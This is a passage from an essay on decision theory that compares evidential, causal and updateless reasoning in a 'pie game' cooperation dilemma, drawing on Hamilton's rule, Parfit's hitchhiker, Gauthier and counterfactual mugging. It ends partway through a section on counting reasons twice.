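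This suggests a rough answer to Christiano's question. Let *s* be the probability that the copy still decides on exactly the same grounds as you, and suppose that otherwise its choice is independent of yours. Then *C* equals *s*. If *s* halves every year, you should grow if the copy left less than about 2.3 years ago and take if it left earlier. If the other player's growth were worth 100 times what you give up by growing, the limit would be about 6.6 years. Nobody knows the real rate, and it surely differs between decisions. When two options are nearly tied, even a headache may make the copies choose differently.

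A statement that another player is "80 percent similar" to you also does not determine the value of *C*. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes treated such a figure as an 80 percent chance that both players would make the same choice, and cooperated. At other times it defected, reasoning that both players would notice that defecting dominates.

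### More than two groups

In the version with *n* groups, where each can add *G* for all to split or take *t* from the rest, you give up *t* − *G*/*n* by growing. If all the others did the same, you would receive *G* − *G*/*n* from their growth and keep the *t* that they would have taken from you. When *C* is the same for each of the others, growing is better if

*C* > (*t* − *G*/*n*) / (*t* + *G* − *G*/*n*).

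With *G* = 4 and *t* = 3, the threshold is 1/5 for two groups and 2.6/6.6, or about 0.39, for ten. It rises as more groups join but never passes 3/7, or about 0.43. If *C* varies from group to group, the threshold applies to the average. For example, if four of the nine other groups think much as you do, with a *C* of 0.9, and your choice is no evidence about what the other five will do, the average is 0.4, just above the threshold for ten groups.

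If each act of growth is worth 2 units to every group, as with the vaccine recipe, the threshold falls as the number of groups rises. You still give up only 1 unit by growing, but every other group's growth now brings you 2 units, so the threshold is 1/(2*n* + 1), or just under 0.05 for ten groups. A weak link to many other groups can therefore justify growing a shared resource like this, even where it would not justify growing a pie that has to be divided.

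### Adding kindness

You may also care a little about the other player. Let *K* be the weight you give to one unit of its payoff, where one of your own counts as 1. If you grow, the other player gets 5 more units, which are worth 5*K* to you. If it also becomes more likely by *C* to grow, you expect to gain 5*C*, but you should also count the unit that the other player gives up by growing, which is worth *KC* to you. Growing is better when

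5*K* + 5*C* − *KC* > 1.

The last term is usually small. If *K* and *C* are both 0.1, the left side is 0.99, just below the threshold, whereas under the simpler rule that *K* + *C* must exceed 1/5, you would be exactly at the threshold. *K* can also be negative. If you count each unit a rival holds as a loss of a tenth of a unit, *C* must exceed about 0.29 before you should grow.

In 2022 Christiano applied this kind of reasoning to a game with higher stakes. Two civilizations see each other through a wormhole, know they will never meet again, and each send one person to play. A player who cooperates runs a 1 percent risk of dying. A player who defects imposes a 2 percent risk of death on the other. Christiano's rule was to cooperate when *K* + *C* exceeds 0.5, with *K* now standing for how much you value the other player's survival compared with your own. (He added a term for reciprocity,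 which arises when the other player predicts your choice and responds to the prediction.)

The full calculation for this game gives *K* + *C* − *KC*/2 > 0.5. Christiano's version drops the cross-term, which again reflects what the other player gives up by cooperating. If *K* and *C* are equal, each has to reach about 0.27 instead of 0.25, so the simpler rule is a good approximation. It is exact when either is zero. Christiano chose the ratio of 2 to 1 only as an example. He thought it fairly robust that you should cooperate when the ratio is large enough, unless you want the other player to die.

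### Hamilton's rule

Biologists have used nearly the same inequality for sixty years. W. D. Hamilton wanted to explain why animals help their relatives at a cost to themselves. Under the rule he proposed in 1964, as stated in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025), natural selection favors a cooperative behavior if *br* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the recipient, *c* is the cost to the actor, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an *r* of 1/2, so the rule predicts that they will cooperate when *b* is more than twice *c* (*Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations*). In the pie game, *b* is 5 and *c* is 1, so full siblings and half siblings (*r* = 1/4) would grow, and first cousins (*r* = 1/8) would take.

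Brian Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, showed that the match is exact for games like this one. He imagined a large population whose members meet in pairs and play a game for offspring. If they meet at random, cooperators and defectors face the same mix of partners, but if cooperators tend to meet cooperators, you have to calculate each type's average payoff from the partners it actually meets. Skyrms pointed out that this is the formula in Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision*, the standard source for EDT.

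Skyrms then took a game in which a cooperator pays a fixed cost to give its partner a fixed benefit. Cooperation spreads when the benefit multiplied by a difference in probabilities exceeds the cost. That difference is the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator, minus the probability that a defector meets one. It is *C*, except that it now measures who meets whom instead of what you can infer from your choice. The pie game has this form, with a starting payoff of 5, a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1.

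His result shows that growers can end up better off than takers on average, even though each grower gives up a unit. It does not show that an individual ought to grow. Theodore Bergstrom's *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, which Skyrms recommends for a fuller treatment, assumes that each individual is "hardwired" to cooperate or defect, so nobody in the model has a decision to make. A defender of CDT can accept all of the mathematics and say that growers prosper because they have good partners. If your sister carries a gene for growing, she got it from your parents, and nothing you do today will remove it, so you would have one more unit if you alone took.

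Biologists have a version of this dispute. *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory* compares two mathematically equivalent ways of modeling altruism and argues that only one, the inclusive fitness approach, separates the causes properly.

Popular accounts of Hamilton's rule often suggest that an animal should value a relative's offspring at *r* times its own, as if *r* measured kindness instead of correlation. The distinction doesn't affect the threshold in the pie game, where a *K* above 1/5 or a *C* above 1/5 is enough, but it matters a great deal in other games. Hamilton himself suggested in 1971 adding to each player's payoff a fraction *r* of its partner's. Skyrms tried this on clones, for whom *r* is 1, in a game where each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 7 and a lone cooperator gets 1. Each player's revised payoff is 6 if both cooperate,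 4 if both defect and 8 if only one defects. Each player then does better by doing the opposite of its partner, so Hamilton's method predicts a mixed population. Yet clones that only ever meet their own type get 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so cooperation should take over.

The same thing happens when people make decisions. In Skyrms's game, a player who values the other's payoff as much as her own, but whose choice is no evidence about the other's, should defect against a likely cooperator, because if the other does cooperate, they get 8 in total instead of 6. According to EDT, a selfish player facing a perfect copy should cooperate. The two cases call for different choices, so you cannot simply add *K* to *C* in such a game.

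*C* alone may not be enough either, because the better choice can depend on both probabilities and not only on the gap between them. Suppose the lone taker's payoff in the pie game is 16 instead of 10, and *C* is 0.5. If the other player grows with probability 0.5 when you grow and never when you take, growing is worth 6.5 and taking 5, so growing is better. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, growing is worth 8.5 and taking 9.4, so taking is better.

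Biologists faced the same complication. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, explain that Hamilton's original derivation assumed that costs and benefits are additive. Others have extended the rule to non-additive payoffs by redefining cost and benefit as regression coefficients. But Okasha and Martens found that a hypothetical experiment would give a different cost for a social action than the regression definition does. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, instead derives a nested family of rules, each for a different way that fitness can depend on behavior.

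### Facts you already know

Even between ordinary people with a lot in common, *C* may be tiny. Suppose you and the other player grew up in the same town. In half of all towns, 80 percent of people grow, and in the other half, 20 percent do. If you don't know which kind of town yours is, your own choice is evidence about it. The probability that the other player grows is 0.68 if you grow and 0.32 if you take, so *C* is 0.36 and you should grow. But you probably do know what your town is like. If you know that 80 percent of people there grow, the other player grows with probability 0.8 whatever you do, so *C* is 0 and taking has the higher expected payoff, 9 rather than 8.

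Philosophers say that the fact about the town *screens off* your choice from the other player's, because once you know it, you learn nothing more about their choice from your own. When the fact is something you can notice in yourself, such as an urge to take, they call this the tickle defence. It was originally a defence of EDT against cases like the one about people who avoid the doctor. Soares and Fallenstein credit Ellery Eells with the argument that enough self-knowledge usually keeps an evidential reasoner from making such mistakes. But self-knowledge also removes much of the evidential reason to cooperate.

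In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that most of the everyday examples fail for this reason. Soares had suggested that problems like Newcomb's are everywhere, because people constantly leak information about how they make decisions. One of his examples was a job candidate whose demeanor affects both how boldly she acts and how much the interviewer likes her. DiGiovanni agrees that she should resolve to be bold, but thinks the resolution works causally, by making her look confident. If she arrives without that resolution and notices that she is shy, a sudden bold answer will not undo the impression she has already made. DiGiovanni assumes only that people know their own motives well enough to remove any correlation strong enough to affect the decision. In the pie game, this would mean bringing *C* below 1/5.

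*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) quotes at length the philosopher Arif Ahmed's answer to the tickle defence. Ahmed concedes that if what two players share affects them through an inclination they can already feel, their choices give them no further evidence about each other. But they may instead share a way of deliberating whose result depends partly on chance. In that case, you can't tell where your deliberation will end from what you wanted at the start or which way you were leaning halfway through. You find that out only by deciding, so until then your decision is still evidence about the other player's.

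Ahmed's answer seems right for copies and for people who reason in very similar ways. It is less clear how often strangers share a way of deliberating, as opposed to a culture, temperament or set of opinions they could have described beforehand. Christiano found *C* very hard to estimate in his wormhole game. He thought it was probably not zero but might well be extremely small, partly because you will already have seen other people play similar games. He also thought the effective correlation was probably much larger for someone who follows updateless decision theory (UDT), under which you choose a rule as if you had not yet learned such facts. A tiny *C* may still matter if you think the universe contains an enormous number of players like you and you care what happens to them.

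*C* also depends on how far your own deliberation has gone. Suppose two copies follow the same argument, but each has an independent 2 percent chance of mistakenly reaching the opposite conclusion. If you think the argument is equally likely to favor growing or taking, *C* is about 0.92. Once you are 99.9 percent sure that it favors taking, *C* falls to about 0.04. If you then found yourself growing, you would most likely have made a mistake, and your mistake would be almost no evidence of what the copy does. Soares and Fallenstein describe an extreme case, an agent that would choose the best action only if cosmic rays had damaged it. They count this against EDT, since an unlikely act may be evidence about the accident that caused it. A player who is nearly certain to take can therefore lose the evidential reason for growing, even though the copy is as similar as ever.

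### Players who know little about each other

Neal, a statistician, defends taking when neither player knows much about how the other makes decisions, which is the situation most people would be in. In his example, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each authorized a payment of $1 million to the other, and each can secretly change it to a payment of $1,000 to herself. They care only about money, and both will flee the country afterwards. The payoffs are the same as in Lewis's dilemma, so EDT favors cooperating whenever *C* exceeds 0.001.

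Neal asks where such a correlation would come from. He supposes that Alice sees herself as a typical member of some population of embezzlers, and knows nothing relevant about Sue except that she belongs to it too. Alice does not know what fraction of this population would cooperate, so if she cooperates, she should raise her estimate of that fraction a little, and therefore her estimate of the chance that Sue will cooperate. If she already knew the fraction, and each embezzler chose independently, her own choice would give her no evidence about what Sue will do.

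He works this out by treating Alice's background knowledge as if she had already watched *N* embezzlers make the same choice. Her own choice counts as one more observation, and *C* is 1/(*N* + 1). For Alice, EDT favors cooperating until her background knowledge is worth about 1,000 observations. In the pie game, four observations bring *C* down to the break-even point of 1/5. Almost everyone has watched more than four people choose between a common good and their own advantage. So if all you know about the other group's members is that they are people, taking is usually the right choice under EDT as well as CDT.

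Growing can be the better choice even if you expect the other group to take. Suppose you think the other group will grow with probability 0.31 if you grow and 0.10 if you take. Then *C* is 0.21, and growing is slightly better, at 5.55 against 5.50, even though it will probably leave you with only 4. Neal doubts that supporters of EDT would really take only the opaque box in the matching version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is right about 20 percent of the people who take one box and 90 percent of those who take both. They would have to leave the $1,000 behind while believing that the opaque box was probably empty. He suspects that people would find it easier to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with the same odds.

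Neal thinks Alice should defect whatever her estimate of *C*. Lewis had treated each prisoner as a rough simulation of the other, but Neal replies that Sue simulates Alice no better than she simulates any other embezzler. If embezzlers from a single population meet at random, the cooperators end up $1,000 poorer on average than the defectors.

Cooperators can do better than defectors only if people belong to groups with different rates of cooperation and tend to meet members of their own group. This is Hamilton's rule with groups in place of families. Neal still recommends defecting, because Alice does not control which group she belongs to. He suspects that people who feel she should cooperate are morally objecting to the assumption that she cares only about herself.

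This position is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who accepts the symmetry argument. An evidential reasoner thinks Alice should expect more money if she cooperates, because cooperating would suggest that she and Sue come from a cooperative group. This reasoning doesn't assume that Alice controls her group. If Alice knows which group she is in and how often its members cooperate, the evidential reasoner will also tell her to defect. Neal's case against cooperating is therefore most persuasive when Alice knows a lot about people like herself, but the two theories hardly disagree in that situation.

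In a sharper example from Neal, about politics, you are tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. Your tolerance has had the stronger effect, so you support the liberal candidate. You believe that conscientious people decide whether to vote in much the same way as one another, while everyone else decides more impulsively. If you vote, this suggests that more conscientious people will vote, and most of them support the other side. Under EDT, you should therefore stay at home, even if voting is no burden. Neal finds this reasoning bizarre, but the example at least shows that similarity can work against you. A group deciding whether to grow has to ask which others its choice is correlated with, and what those others would do with their resources.

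### Programs that are almost the same

Functional decision theory (FDT) and some versions of UDT give a reason to grow against a perfect copy without treating your choice as evidence. Under these theories, you suppose that your decision procedure gives a certain output, then work out what follows wherever that procedure is running, including in the copy.

Suppose the copy's code changes slightly, so that it no longer computes quite the same thing. Strictly speaking, it is now a different procedure, and its output is a separate mathematical fact. If you suppose that your own procedure returns "grow" and hold every other fact fixed, the other player's choice doesn't change. Taking then beats growing by 1 unit, as it does under CDT. On this strict reading, any real difference between the programs removes the reason to cooperate.

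If you use conditional probabilities instead, the case for growing weakens gradually as the programs become less alike. Suppose two programs try to work out what an ideal reasoner would do, but use different shortcuts. Each gets the ideal answer 95 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and you initially think "grow" and "take" are equally likely to be the ideal answer. The programs then agree about 90 percent of the time, and *C* is 0.81. Growing remains the better choice as long as each program finds the ideal answer more than about 72 percent of the time. Because the change is gradual, some people who like the updateless approach prefer to combine it with conditional probabilities. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents a theory of learning agents that also takes the gradual view, treating a choice to cooperate as evidence that similar agents will do the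 same.

The two readings also disagree about an opponent who matches you 90 percent of the time. If the opponent is a perfect copy with a faulty button that registers the wrong choice one time in ten, the shared procedure still determines what both players try to do, so the strict reading favors growing, with 8.5 against 5.5. If it is a different program that happens to have agreed with you in 90 percent of past games, the strict reading favors taking, while EDT still favors growing, provided that nothing you know screens off the correlation. Soares and Fallenstein recommend cooperating at a 90 percent match and describe the link between the players as logical, but it is easy to justify their recommendation by such a link only when the mismatches come from something like the faulty button.

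There is always some chance that two programs are running exactly the same procedure, but in the pie game that chance would have to exceed 1/5 to justify cooperating, and there are endless ways to approximate an ideal calculation. Soares makes a better argument, that the players need to share only the part that makes the decision. Two large programs can differ in a million lines and still call the same short routine when they face a prisoner's dilemma. This helps only if the routine settles the choice. If each program first runs its own checks on whether to trust the routine, those checks may differ.

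DiGiovanni doubts that a shared decision theory would be enough to produce such a routine. Two agents who use the same theory, such as two people who agree with Hofstadter, may still describe the problem differently, notice different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts in their calculations.

Defenders of the strict theories can also argue that the programs need not count as separate. A model of how calculations depend on one another is a tool for making decisions, and its builder can choose how much detail to include. If two programs differ only in how they round the seventh decimal place, a sensible model might treat them as one. But then the theory needs a rule for which differences to ignore. The size of the difference in code is a poor guide, because swapping the labels on two buttons takes one line and reverses every choice, while a complete rewrite may change no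 choices at all. Conditional probabilities avoid a sharp boundary, but you still have to estimate how likely one program is to grow given what another does, often without being able to run either.

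## What if you see the other's choice first, or the other has no choice?

If you can watch the other player choose, you don't need to estimate how likely it is to grow. Christiano asked whether this should change your own choice, and what you should do if the other player has no choice. The argument from correlation fails in both cases, because your choice can't be evidence about something you have already seen or something that will never happen. Any remaining reason to grow has to come from what you would have wanted before you learned what the other player chose, or that it had no choice.

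### The sequential pie game

Suppose one group in the pie game moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. If the first group grows the pie, the second gets 10 by taking and 9 by growing. If the first group takes, the second gets 5 by taking and 4 by growing. The second group therefore takes in either case. The first group can work this out, so it expects 4 from growing and 5 from taking, and it takes as well. Both end up with 5. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction because it starts from the last move and works back to the first.

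David Hume described such a case two centuries before game theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and each needs the other's help with the harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later expects no help once his neighbor's corn is harvested, so he gives none, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

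In a stag hunt, letting one player move first solves the coordination problem. In the earlier version, where growth requires everyone's cooperation, a second player who has seen the first choose to grow gets 9 by growing and 8 by taking, so the first player can safely grow. In the pie game, the second player still does better by taking, even when sure that the other has cooperated.

If the first player knows that the second will copy its move, it gets 9 by growing and 5 by taking. But whatever the first move is, the second player does at least as well by always taking as by any other rule for her reply, so mutual taking is still the only equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that this remains true if both players fix their first moves and their replies in advance and a referee then assigns the roles at random.

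Two copies can do better, because they will have the same plan. The table gives the payoffs when both follow the same plan and a fair coin decides who moves first.

| Plan that both copies follow | Payoff if first | Payoff if second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow first; answer growth with growth | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Grow first; answer growth with taking | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Take first; answer taking with growth | 10 | 4 | 7 |
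| Take first; answer taking with taking | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The best plan is to grow if you move first, and to grow if the other has already grown. A complete plan also has to say what to do if the other takes, though this never happens between copies who both follow the plan. If anyone else takes first, you should take too, since growing would leave you a unit worse off and reward the taker.

### Why EDT takes after seeing growth

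An evidential reasoner would adopt the best plan before the game, but under EDT she chooses an act when the time comes, given everything she has observed by then. In the simultaneous game, her growing would be evidence that the copy grows too. Once she has seen the copy grow, the probability that it grew is 1 whether she grows or takes. *C* is therefore 0, the limiting case of screening off, and she takes because 10 is more than 9. The copy that moves first can predict her reply by asking what it would do in her place, so it takes, and each gets 5.

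MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show the same thing with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if it predicts that you will take just that box when you see what is in it. Your choice is no longer evidence about contents you can see, so EDT favors taking both boxes, as CDT does. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory *updateless* if it compares options without conditioning on what the agent has observed. An updateless reasoner compares rules, such as "take one box even if I see the million", by how well someone following each one can expect to do.

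The evidential copies each get 4 units less when the second sees the first's move. If the second could put on a blindfold in plain view of the first, they would be back in the simultaneous game and would both grow, provided the order of moves didn't affect how they reasoned. The second would give up almost 4 units for the blindfold. An evidential reasoner can't ignore what she sees, so free information can hurt her. This is strange because we usually think free information can't hurt someone who is able to ignore it.

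Many people who favor taking one box seem to have reasons other than EDT. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz found that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class accepted EDT. After some discussion, many agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both are transparent. They were impressed by the advantages of committing to one box, which don't depend on what you can see when you choose.

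### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit gave the best-known example of such an advantage in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Your car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and the only other driver is a stranger. You have no money on you, so you promise him a large reward on arrival if he drives you home. But you can't lie convincingly, and you never do anything that you believe will be worse for you. Once you are home, paying will be worse for you, so you won't pay. You know this and the driver can tell, so he refuses and you spend the night in the desert.

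Parfit argued that you can't simply decide to keep the promise in order to get home, because you can't decide to do something when you know that you won't do it. You would have to become trustworthy, which means becoming someone who sometimes does what is worse for herself.

In the later version described in Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town, and a hitchhiker who wouldn't pay dies in the desert. According to the article, the example has the advantage that the driver has ordinary motives, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a strange experiment for no obvious reason.

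The hitchhiker is like the second player in the sequential pie game. Suppose the first player can tell whether the second player would grow the pie in return, and grows it only if she would. The second player then gets 9 if she would reciprocate and 5 if she wouldn't. Being disposed to reciprocate gains her 4 units, even though it makes her give up 1 unit when her turn comes.

The first player doesn't have to be a perfect judge of character. If it judges her correctly with probability *r*, a reciprocator gets 9 when it is right and 5 when it is wrong, for an average of 5 + 4*r*. Someone who would take gets 5 when it is right and 10 when it is wrong, or 10 − 5*r* on average. Reciprocators do better when *r* is above 5/9, which is not much better than guessing. (The best thing of all would be to look like a reciprocator and then take, but few people could count on managing this.)

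### Gauthier and Danielson

The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), tried to show on this basis that it is rational to keep agreements even when you would gain by breaking them. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, explains the two kinds of agent that Gauthier compared. A straightforward maximizer keeps an agreement only when that is the best act available to her. A constrained maximizer is willing to do her part in a fair joint plan as long as she expects to do better that way than if nobody cooperated, after allowing for the chance that others won't do theirs.

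In the pie game, each group gets 5 if neither grows the pie. Growing is worth 4 + 5*q* when the other group grows with probability *q*, so the constrained maximizer grows whenever *q* is above 1/5. The threshold for *C* is also 1/5, but *C* is a different quantity from *q*. If the other group has a 30 percent chance of growing whatever you do, *C* is 0 and an evidential reasoner takes, for an expected 6.5. The constrained maximizer grows, for an expected 5.5, because she compares growing with the 5 she would get if neither group grew, not with what she could get by taking. In the sequential game, she grows once she has seen the other group grow, and gets 9.

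Peter Danielson favored a less generous rule, which he called reciprocal cooperation: you cooperate only if the other player would cooperate if you did and would defect if you didn't. Against a player who grows unconditionally, a constrained maximizer grows and gets 9, while a reciprocal cooperator takes and gets 10. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Danielson wrote computer programs that approximate the two rules, and they do equally well against constant defectors, constrained maximizers and reciprocal cooperators.

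Danielson's rule helps test what the hitchhiker case shows. If the driver gives lifts to everyone, trustworthy or not, your willingness to pay did not get you home, and the argument from good policies gives you no reason to pay. You may still have other reasons, such as morality or liking the driver. Likewise, seeing the other group grow is not in itself a reason to grow in return, because it might have grown even if you had been the kind of player who takes.

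You often won't know this, but reciprocating can be the better policy even if most first players would grow whoever they met. Among the first players who would grow if they met a reciprocator, let *d* be the fraction who would take if they met anyone else. A reciprocator gets 9 from each of these players. A player who takes gets 5 from that fraction and 10 from the rest, or 10 − 5*d* on average. Reciprocating is therefore better when *d* is above 1/5, meaning that more than one in five of the people who might help you care whether you return help.

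### Is it rational to act on a useful disposition?

Gauthier went further and held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit answered with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe, and will probably kill the whole family even if he does. The man swallows a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to flee. Parfit called this "rational irrationality" because the man was rational to take the drug even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

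Gauthier replied that the man's crazy acts are rational because they convince the robber that threats are useless. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) changed the example so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The man now beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and none of this helps to drive the robber away. On Gauthier's view these acts would still be rational, because they result from a state that is good for him to be in, but Parfit found this very hard to believe.

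In his other main example, you and I are on a desert island, and neither of us can deceive the other. You keep threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make me your slave, and I protect myself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational for me to refuse and die. He later held that I need not stick to a disposition once I have reason to think that acquiring it made my life worse. Parfit replied that even if the disposition had saved my life some time ago, so that acquiring it was good for me on the whole, I would still be foolish to die over a coconut.

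Gauthier could have said instead that a disposition must be worth having at the moment of acting, but this would undermine what he wanted to say about promises. If you can break a promise quickly and in secret, being trustworthy helped you when you made the promise but is only a disadvantage now.

MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, makes this objection about the prisoner's dilemma itself. A disposition to cooperate benefits you by inducing the other player to cooperate. Once the other player has acted, it can only make you give up a unit. A disposition to defect is then better, and you should switch to it if you can. If you had made the disposition to cooperate irrevocable, you would cooperate, but only because it forced you to.

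These objections show that an act doesn't become rational just because it comes from a useful disposition. But paying the driver is not much like burning the manuscripts. The robber leaves because the man is immune to threats, and the fire is a by-product of that immunity. If the man had locked his study before he took the drug, he would have been just as safe and kept his manuscripts. The hitchhiker has no similar option, because the driver wants to know whether she will pay, so she can't get the lift without being disposed to pay.

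Parfit argued that even with promises, only the disposition is necessary, and the acts it leads to are unwelcome side effects. This is plausible for a human hitchhiker, who might change their mind on the road, but less plausible for a deterministic program that the driver has read correctly. If the program didn't pay in town, the driver would have misread it, contrary to our assumption.

The coconut case is harder to explain away. My refusal is what should have deterred you from making the threat. Someone who judges acts by the best policy has to say that I should refuse and die, provided such threats are rare enough and the policy protects me well enough the rest of the time. Some people will accept this, and others will see it as a good reason not to judge acts by policies.

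Gauthier also objected to the standard theory of rational choice because people who follow it can do worse, by their own standards, than people who don't. Parfit disagreed. He argued that someone who accepts the theory should make herself trustworthy if she can, and merely has to regard some of her later acts as irrational. Samuel Fullhart argues more generally that a theory can be self-defeating in this way and still be consistent and able to guide action. A player can take after seeing the other player grow, and wish that something had bound her to grow too, without contradicting herself.

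MacIntosh's own solution was to change what you want. He argued that it can be rational to come to prefer cooperating with people who have suitable preferences, and that cooperating with them then gets you what you most want. In the pie game, the second player would only need to value each of the other's units more than a fifth as much as one of her own. After seeing the first player grow the pie, she would grow it too because she wanted to. This avoids the conflict between disposition and act, but it works by making her less selfish. A player whose preferences have not changed still has no reason to give up the unit.

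### When only one player can choose

Suppose each group starts with 5 units, as before, but only one of them can act. If the chooser grows, each group gets 2 more units and ends with 7. If the chooser takes, it ends with 8 and leaves the other group with 2. Growing instead of taking again leaves the chooser with 1 unit less and the other group with 5 more. But the other group has no choice to make, so it can't reciprocate, and the chooser's decision can't be evidence about what it will choose. A selfish chooser therefore takes under both CDT and EDT, even if the other group is a perfect copy of it.

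Now suppose a fair coin decides which of two copies will be the chooser, and they can agree on a rule before the toss. If the rule is to grow, each gets 7 however the coin lands. If the rule is to take, each has an even chance of 8 or 2, which averages 5, so they should agree to grow. But after the toss, the chooser can get 8 instead of 7 by breaking the rule.

A rule of growing can be better for you even if the coin is biased in your favor. If you will be the chooser with probability *p*, taking is worth 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 6*p* on average, and growing is still worth 7. Growing is therefore better in advance whenever *p* is below 5/6. If *p* is 0.9, taking is worth 7.4, so you should refuse to agree to a rule of growing.

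This calculation assumes that the other player would follow the same rule as you. If it might not, let *C* measure how much more likely it is to adopt the rule of growing when you do. By adopting that rule, you lose 1 unit if you become the chooser, and you gain an expected 5*C* if the other player does. Growing is better in advance when

5*C*(1 − *p*) > *p*.

If a fair coin decides who chooses, and you pick your rule before you see how it lands, *C* has to be above 1/5. That is the same threshold as in the simultaneous game, so cooperating is no harder to justify here. If you have a three-in-four chance of being the chooser, *C* has to be above 0.6.

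Even afterwards, an evidential reasoner may have a reason to grow if the game isn't isolated. If you are the chooser today and a copy of you will be the chooser tomorrow without learning what you did, your choice is still evidence about the copy's, so you should grow if *C* exceeds 1/5. You lose this reason only when nothing you care about still depends on a choice like yours that you haven't yet seen.

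### The veil of ignorance

Economists and philosophers have long used this kind of uncertainty to think about justice. John Harsanyi imagined someone choosing between societies, with an equal chance of being anyone in the one they chose. He argued that a rational person would choose the society in which people are best off on average. John Rawls later made the idea famous as the veil of ignorance, but he concluded that people behind the veil would judge societies by the position of the worst off. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* describes the veil's association with Rawls as unfortunate, since Harsanyi's version came first and has more rigorous mathematics.

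Both rules favor growing in the one-sided game. The average is 7 if the chooser grows and 5 if it takes, and the worse-off group gets 7 instead of 2. The rules would disagree if taking were very productive. If a taker ended up with 13 and left the other group with 3, the average would be 8, so Harsanyi's rule would favor taking, but Rawls's would still favor growing because the worse-off group would get 3 instead of 7.

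Harsanyi's calculation is the one we used for the fair coin, but he stipulates equal chances. How much the veil favors cooperation depends on how much it hides. A group that knows it has a 90 percent chance of being the chooser shouldn't agree to a rule of growing. If the veil hides which group has the 90 percent chance and which has the 10 percent chance, each has an even chance of being the chooser, and both should agree to the rule.

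Christiano wanted the veil to give reasons to people pursuing their own ends. In the passage that *Considerations for growing the pie* quotes, he applied it even to people who can tell afterwards that they won't share in the gains. This is a more demanding use of the veil than Harsanyi's or Rawls's. They used it to work out what would be fair or best overall, so they didn't have to show that a selfish person who already knows her position would gain by complying. Gauthier, who did want to show something like that, let his bargainers know who they were.

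*Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014) points out that there is no veil of ignorance in the real world. A king knows he is the king and would like to keep oppressing people. The essay turns to a model without a veil, in which a hundred men of known and unequal strength can make agreements that a god will enforce. The players in our game, however, cannot make enforceable agreements.

### Bargains that nobody made

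The king's objection is that someone who knows his position has no reason to honor a bargain that he never made. A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging tests this in its purest form. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin and then tells you about the arrangement. Since the coin came up tails, it asks you for 1 unit. If the coin had come up heads, it would have given you 5 units, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. (The usual version has $100 and $10,000.)

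Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth an average of 2 units, half of 5 minus half of 1. The rule of growing is worth the same in the one-sided game, where it raises your average from 5 to 7. But in the one-sided game, another group gets 5 units when you grow, whereas in counterfactual mugging your payment benefits nobody you care about. You lose a unit because being someone who pays would have earned you 5 if the coin had landed the other way, and you know that it didn't.

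People who would pay follow the rule that does best over all the ways the coin could have landed, weighted by how likely each was beforehand. They don't usually claim that an agreement binds them. Paying the predictor is a bit like paying an insurance premium in a year when your house doesn't burn down, except that you agreed to buy the insurance. People who refuse to pay the predictor say this difference is decisive.

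It seems to matter whether you knew about the game before the toss. Suppose you did, and would gladly have signed a contract to pay if you lost, but had no chance to. If you then refuse to pay, you are acting against a plan you preferred, and your only excuse is that you have learned the result of the toss, which the plan already allowed for. You might well regard that as a failure to carry out your own plan. If you hear about the game only after the toss, you never considered the plan beforehand, and you have to imagine what you would have wanted.

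The king is an even weaker example for Christiano's side. He was born the heir, so his probability of being king was never one half. To give him a reason to stop oppressing people, we would have to tell him to choose as if he didn't know something he has always known. The coin cases don't show that he should, because they start from odds that someone really faced. A selfish king can consistently agree to honor every coin-toss bargain and continue the oppression.

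Even people who would pay in counterfactual mugging disagree about how much knowledge to set aside. Suppose who chooses in the one-sided game depends on whether the millionth digit of pi is odd or even. Before you compute the digit, you should think the two equally likely and prefer the rule of growing, for the same reason as with the coin. After you compute it, you know the other case is mathematically impossible, so giving up a unit for its sake seems even stranger than giving one up because a coin might have landed differently. But if you could have rewritten your decision procedure before the calculation, you would have made it grow. If you set aside no knowledge, you take whenever you have seen growth, but if you set aside all of it, you may make sacrifices for people who could not have existed. Anyone who judges policies from an earlier standpoint has to choose which one, and it is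 hard to find one that isn't arbitrary.

### Counting the same reason twice

In the one-sided game, a kind chooser grows because the other group gains 5 units, and a selfish chooser who thinks in policies grows because she could have been the one to gain them. Someone who is kind and also thinks in policies might be counting one reason twice if she adds these together.

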